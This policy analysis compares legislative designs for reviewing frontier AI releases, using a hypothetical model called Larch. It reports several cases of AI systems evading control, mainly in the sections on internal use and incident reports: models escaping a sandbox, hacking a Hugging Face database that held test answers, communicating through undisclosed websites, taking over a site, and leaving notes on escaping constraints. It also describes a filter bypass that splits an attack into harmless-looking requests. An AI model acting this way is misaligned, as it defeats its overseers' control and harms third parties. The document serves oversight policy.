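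Such agencies have had supporters in Washington for some time. A Senate bill in the Congress that ended in January 2025 would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, wants an independent AI safety agency. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

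Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a partial version of release approval, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme, and developers would have to take part and hand over information before releasing an advanced system, but they wouldn't need a favourable result. A developer that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill.

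The most serious objection is that nobody has yet agreed on what a model must do to pass. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote of June's informal restrictions that the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. Without an agreed test, officials at an approval agency would still exercise the kind of discretion that critics fear, even if more staff shortened the queue.

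#### Notification with a waiting period

The American AI Security Act would set a 30-day NSA review, which officials could extend by another 30 days. De Mooy also favours a maximum review period. Both would give developers a date they can plan around.

A waiting period gives the least protection when officials are busiest. If three developers file in the same week and the agency can review only two models properly, the third may be released almost untested. A developer might even file in a busy week on purpose. The agency could guard against this by starting the waiting period only when a file is complete, but it might then be tempted to declare every file incomplete to gain time.

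#### Certification by licensed private bodies

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, wants a competitive market of "independent verifiers". The government would set the goal and license the verifiers, which would choose the tests and improve them as the technology changed. Private bodies can also pay more than a government agency for people who understand frontier models.

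Obernolte and Trahan first proposed the idea in their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it until 2029. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft.

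Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each hire a licensed verifier, which would report to the Commerce Department and the company at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. It could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. However, a developer would not need the verifier's consent to release a model.

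Fathom describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures somebody. The main penalty would therefore be losing their licence, which Commerce might hesitate to revoke if only two or three qualified verifiers existed.

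Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on October 7, ties audits more closely to release. According to MeriTalk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophes, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing covered models. Government testers and outside experts would also keep testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the plan as principles for later legislation. That legislation would have to specify whether a failed audit blocks a release, and so whether private auditors have a veto.

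The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the evaluation methods and certified assessors do not exist yet and will take years to build. It sees a particular danger in overriding state laws before they are ready. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because its ban on state rules about transparency, audits and incident reporting has no delayed start date. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's target. Large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the verifiers' assessments would start later still. For at least a year, large developers might therefore be free of the state requirements without yet having to meet all the federal ones.

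LawAI, a legal think tank, called the longer June draft "the best attempt" so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it in that form. It wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give federal officials stronger powers.

#### Supervision of the company

Bank supervisors examine how a bank manages risk rather than approving each loan. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise check their testing, security and internal use of models, and order improvements at any time.

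The FRONTIER Act has elements of this design, though no current bill adopts it completely. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, duties would increase with a developer's size. Large developers would have to register, pay a fee and undergo an annual audit, and very large ones would also need a verifier. Commerce could order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model. The assessments would cover internal use as well as releases, whereas approval of each release would not cover internal use.

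This design would handle updates well because supervision would be continuous. Its main fault is that a well-managed company could still release a dangerous model without anyone outside the company having decided that the model was acceptable. The size limits also leave gaps. A developer counts as very large only if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A company that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need a verifier.

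#### Free release with an emergency power

The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models. The proposal might also let Congress override a restriction, whatever legal authority the government used to impose it.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is narrower than that, but it would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still use export controls for another stated reason. Lutnick's letter in June cited the danger of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models, and lawyers could argue for months about whether that counts as an imminent catastrophic risk.

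According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold of harm but limits the causes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping control. It would also require evaluators to register with Commerce and report imminent risks within 72 hours. No federal agency other than Commerce could act to suspend a model. Anthropic has obvious reasons to favor this bill after its experience in June.

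OpenAI's proposal for a federal evaluator without a veto would be weaker than any of the five designs unless Congress added a power to stop a model.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would intervene latest. It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. This would be useful against an AI agent already attacking computers, but it would not prevent the first attack. The September Senate draft would presumably allow earlier action because it includes a power to block unsafe models.

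Waiting for an emergency is also this design's chief weakness. Officials may know that a safeguard is poor but be unable to act because they cannot show that a catastrophe is imminent. Even Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such gaps earlier.

### What the elections and the federal task force have changed

The November elections have so far affected these bills' chances of passing more than their contents. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Crowell & Moring date it to June, when the longer draft came out). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on July 23 and lists no later action. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

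Trahan is already rewriting her draft. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than federal law, which would address part of LawAI's objection. It would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The changes might win over Democrats who disliked the earlier draft, but any bill will need Republican votes in the Senate.

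Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it from January, so her framework has better prospects than it did in October. House Democrats have not settled who will write an AI bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation and plan to help write bills.

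President Trump still prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to the Associated Press. His Super Intelligence Force, which first met in late October, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for harm, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Liability may make developers more careful, but it applies only after harm has occurred. The Force's report, due around the start of February, could still recommend a different approach.

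Of the five designs, private verification and an emergency power now have the best chance in Congress. They have sponsors in both parties, and Anthropic's draft contains a version of each. Agency approval has prominent individual supporters but no comparable coalition.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who decides on release | Who must prove the case | If officials are silent | Appeal | Nearest current proposal |
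|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an agency | The agency | Developer | Release stays unlawful | Tribunal or court, after a refusal | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, in part |
| Waiting period | Developer, unless the agency objects in time | Government, if it follows the merger model | Release becomes lawful | Court | American AI Security Act |
| Private certification | Licensed evaluator, in the strict form | Developer | The evaluator's decision stands | Licensing authority or court | Cantwell's framework; FRONTIER Act and Great American AI Act, without the veto |
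| Company supervision | Developer | Supervisor, to order changes | Release goes ahead | Court, against the supervisor's orders | FRONTIER Act's duties by size |
| Emergency power | Developer, unless the government suspends the model | Government | Release goes ahead | Hearing and then court, or a judge from the start | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft; AI Kill Switch Act |

Suppose Larch's developer submits the model for testing on January 30 and plans to launch it as a hosted service on March 1. On February 18, in the third week of testing, a tester discovers that users can get around the filter by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests. The developer needs until March 4 to repair the filter, and the testers need another week to check it. A repaired Larch could therefore be ready on March 11 under any of the designs, but the designs differ in whether anyone gets the faulty version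 first.

With agency approval, nobody gets Larch unless officials agree. They would refuse a general launch for now and say that a filter that stops the split requests would be enough. They could still let a few hospital security teams use Larch from March 1 under close monitoring. If the testers are satisfied, the public gets the model on March 11, ten days late, or later still if the official who signs approvals is slow.

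Under a waiting period, officials have 11 days left when the tester finds the fault. If they extend the review in time, they can hold Larch until March 31, or let it launch sooner once the repair works. If nobody has acted on the tester's report by March 1, the developer may launch the faulty version.

A private certifier with a veto would withhold its certificate until March 11. It might come under pressure from the developer, which pays it and could hire someone else next year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier has no veto. If it had earlier judged the developer's safeguards adequate, it would have until February 25 to report that they no longer were, and the developer would have a week to reply, until March 4. The verifier's opinion on the planned repair could come as late as March 11. By then, Larch could lawfully have been on sale for ten days, unless Commerce had issued an emergency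 order.

A company supervisor might learn of the fault the day it was discovered, because its staff would already be following the tests. It could order the developer to improve its filter and might threaten a penalty. A sensible developer would postpone the launch, but one with a competitor launching on March 2 might decide that a fine was cheaper than a delay.

With only an emergency power, the developer would probably launch on March 1 and install the repair on March 4, giving attackers three days with the faulty filter. Commerce could act sooner only by showing that the bypass created an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, which is hard to establish for a fault that will be gone within days. If the developer published Larch's weights on March 1, attackers could keep the faulty version.

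## What release approval cannot reach

A release review begins only when a developer wants to let outsiders use a model, and by then the model may already have done damage. The review also can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded, bind a developer in another country or reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for.

### Internal use

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models without their guardrails. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on July 21.

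Release approval would not have prevented this. US officials had examined GPT-5.6 before its public release, but customers never had access to the version that escaped, and the other model had not reached a release decision. A reviewer would have had to look much earlier, since the behaviour behind the breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months beforehand, according to CyberScoop. The company then missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

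Internal use has other dangers. Researchers often work with unfiltered versions of models, which an insider could misuse or a thief could steal. Models also write much of the code for their successors, so a disobedient one could hide an inconvenient result without anybody noticing. Transformer cites a Reuters report that one internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. The notes were far from successful sabotage, but a test of the finished product would probably not have revealed them.

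State laws do little about this. California and New York set no minimum standard for managing the risks of internal use, and a single science adviser reviews the confidential summaries that California receives, according to Transformer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, applies to the company's released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

#### Safety cases for training runs

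On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring surprises that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a process in which several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do and set blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans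 to make training AI models safer*.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release. Safety cases usually cover deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). During training the system keeps changing, so the argument has to rest mostly on how well the company contains and monitors it. The July breach was a failure of that kind of containment. OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone and should train frontier models without live internet access.

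The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a longer process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before outsiders get access. These are sensible points for a check, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

Dario Amodei's November proposal includes government-mandated risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent testing backed by official power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. A company that waited three months on its own would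 fall behind its rivals, which is presumably why Amodei wants the longer period in law. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Under such a law, Larch's developer would need one assessment before training Larch, another before its engineers used Larch to write code for a successor, and a third before the launch on March 1. The first would be the most speculative, because nobody would yet know that Larch could break into hospital networks.

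Officials would therefore need a warning sign they could read during training. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest shared capability limits, with developers showing that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses one. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which developers can track throughout a run. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to an InfoCom account that draws on TechCrunch. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

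Some outsiders already look at training. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments focus mainly on models in training and internal use. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

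#### The gap between company and public

Delaying releases could make internal use a bigger problem. The commentator Andrew Curran argued that the June restrictions on GPT-5.6 slowed only the release of models, so the gap between what companies have and what the public gets would "steadily widen". In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thezvi agrees that development continues but expects a constant delay to keep the public behind by a fixed amount of time. That seems right for a review of fixed length, but the gap in ability could still grow if progress speeds up, because models would improve more during a 60-day delay.

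The gap leaves defenders waiting for better tools and lawmakers judging AI by models that its developers have already surpassed. Companies may also apply different standards to internal use and public release. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said that the company wanted models to be safe internally too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* relays the remark from CNBC).

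A review before internal use would narrow the gap by delaying the company's access as well as its customers'. It would also slow the developer's own research, whereas a release review mostly delays sales, so developers would probably resist it more. A short release review causes less delay than it seems to, because companies need the first few weeks for other preparations anyway, as thezvi points out.

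### Open-weight models

Officials have to review an open-weight model before its weights are released, because a later review would achieve almost nothing. If testers find a fault in hosted Larch, the developer can repair the filter for every user the same day. Once people have copies of the weights, nobody can make them install the repair, and anyone with modest skill and equipment can train the refusals away. Reviewers would therefore have to judge open Larch almost as if it had no safeguards, and monitoring users could not make up for that.

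A law could require developers to offer a dangerous model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights. Testers would learn how people attack the model while the developer could still withdraw it. But smaller companies and universities might be unable to afford to run the service.

The US framework exempts open models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) presents the exemption as part of an effort not to slow innovation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that, under the framework's text, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open models, but officials have announced no such change.

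Exempting American open models makes some sense if Chinese ones are just as capable and fall outside the framework. A review would then burden Nvidia without keeping any capability from attackers. The argument fails if an American developer plans to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any existing open model, which is when a review would matter most.

#### What a lag of a few months buys

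Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the frontier by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models. If those figures hold, refusing to approve a closed model delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it.

Suppose Larch is ready on January 1 and officials refuse to approve its public release. A similar open model might appear between May and August. Hospitals could use the time before then to find and fix the flaws that Larch exploits, if officials let them use Larch in the meantime. The delay would help much less against biological weapons, because a country can't develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown pathogen in four months.

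The figures also affect how long a review should take. Suppose officials approve Larch after two months, on March 1. If open developers work independently, they catch up around May 1 regardless, and Larch's lead over them after release falls from four months to two. If they mainly train on Larch's answers, they can't start until March 1 and catch up around July 1, so the lead stays at four months. thezvi implicitly assumes that developers work independently when he estimates that a two-month process would cut the American lead over China from nine months to seven. His nine months was a guess from June, well above the later estimates for open models.

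The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Anthropic says it has detected almost 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, though the Chinese companies it named denied some of the accusations or did not respond. The lag may also grow soon. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes November's rule on remote access to chips as aimed at the training of Chinese models. Sources told Reuters that the Chinese developer Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5, might slip from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. According to the account relayed by the Ukrainian site Fraza, Z.AI's competitor Moonshot expects the gap between its large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

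The average lag between open models and the frontier can also mislead, because an open model that is six months behind on most tasks could match the frontier in one dangerous skill if its developer trained it specifically for that skill.

### Foreign models and different national decisions

A refusal works best against a hosted model whose developer is in the country that issues the refusal. The June order against Anthropic cut off users everywhere because the company had to obey the US government. If France alone refused Larch, French customers would lose it, but an attacker in another country could still use it against a French hospital. The refusal would protect French users from bad medical advice much better than from cyberattacks.

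The United States has the same problem with Chinese models. The policy adviser Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Moonshot and Alibaba, which make those models, have little reason to submit them voluntarily to the US government. If officials delay the release of American models, customers may switch to Chinese ones.

Many Americans have already turned to Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report on data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. In August, 60% of the American traffic it handled, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The 60% figure may overstate open-weight use, because OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than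 most to switch models, but it may also understate it, because it leaves out companies that run open models on their own computers.

The government has other ways to discourage the use of foreign models. The administration has considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. It has also weighed trade restrictions on the developers and a public warning. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November the administration was considering a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, but had not restricted the models. These measures might change which models an airline or a bank uses, but they would have little effect on a criminal who downloads the weights.

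Officials can't stop the release of an open Chinese model, but they can test it without anyone's permission on the day it appears and tell hospitals and utilities what it can do.

#### Early access abroad

American officials help decide who gets covered models early, and their allies don't know whether they will be included. The EU declined to comment on this for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and Britain did not respond. The British institute's own agreements with developers let it test models but do not entitle British hospitals to use them.

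A hospital in Ohio might therefore get Larch weeks before one in Lyon, though both run the same software. Worldwide early access would remove that gap but make leaks more likely. Giving the model first to the companies that write the software, wherever they are, might be a workable compromise, since their fixes protect every customer.

#### Could governments accept each other's reviews?

Sharing test results would be the easiest form of recognition. The American and British institutes tested two models together in 2024. A developer would save weeks if both countries accepted its evidence. Accepting another government's decision requires much more trust. Since 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on approvals from certain foreign authorities, including the FDA, but it can still refuse a drug.

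Aviation regulators also accept much of each other's work, but they can quickly stop doing so, as the 737 MAX showed. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European regulators then ran their own review and cleared it about two months after the United States. An AI authority would want the same freedom to act on its own doubts.

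For now, governments have hardly anything to recognise in each other's release systems. The EU makes no release decision, the American benchmarks are secret, and a European official would learn almost nothing from a Chinese filing about whether Larch can attack a hospital. Developers also vary their safeguards by country, so a clearance would have to identify the version that officials tested.

OpenAI wants "compatible international standards", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Agreed formats for test reports and version numbers would be a useful start, and governments could adopt them before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

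### Risks that appear after release

Reviewers will miss problems, as they did with the bypass in Fable 5. An authority needs to hear about them, test the model again and be able to restrict it when it is already in use.

#### Incident reports

Companies have often been slow to disclose incidents. In July, OpenAI revealed that at least ten weeks earlier, an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results against instructions. Reuters later found that the company's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorized communication. The Business Times reports that the agents had also taken over a German website, and that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks.

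State law might not have required a report even on the Hugging Face breach. The legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, says the breach does not seem to qualify under the California, New York or Illinois laws, and complains that "almost nothing qualifies". A duty to report only after deaths or huge financial losses does little to prevent them. The duty should also cover escapes and near misses, including those during training, and reports should be confidential where publishing them would help attackers.

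Support for wider duties is growing. OpenAI has asked Congress for incident-reporting rules. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reports and wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

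Reports need follow-up by somebody who can choose what to examine, as an aviation accident investigator can without the airline setting limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had begun in May.

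#### Renewed testing

Public use gives testers evidence they could not have had before launch, such as which tricks attackers try and which tools customers connect. An authority could repeat its main tests on a schedule and run extra ones after a serious report. For a hosted model, testers could also buy ordinary accounts and check, without warning the developer, whether it has weakened the safeguards officials approved, such as filters. Testers would still need the developer's help to measure what the model can do without its filters.

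#### Withdrawal and the customers who depend on the model

If new tests go badly, the authority may have to withdraw the model from people who rely on it. A hospital that uses Larch to watch its network would lose a defence just as news of a bypass was spreading. If it also used Larch to sort patients' messages, staff would suddenly have to do that by hand. The harm grows as customers build more of their work around a single model, and a replacement may not give the same answers in the same software.

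The power should therefore include smaller steps. Officials could switch off one tool, limit the model to vetted customers, or make the developer return everyone to the last approved version. The last option requires the developer to keep the older version ready to run, which could be a condition of approval. Customers should normally get a few days' notice, although an attack in progress would leave no time for it. Hospitals and utilities could also be required to keep a tested substitute, much as they keep backup generators.

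Too many protections against a shutdown order would defeat its purpose. AI safety advocates objected in October that the court requirement in Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised a revision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A temporary order followed by a hearing within days would address much of that objection, and customers could explain at the hearing how the shutdown was harming them.

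An authority that withdraws hosted models often, or without warning, would give companies another reason to prefer open weights. Companies already like the lower price of open models, and Airbnb told the congressional investigators that these models give it "full flexibility", according to Uren. A government order can't suddenly cut off a model running on a company's own servers, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.
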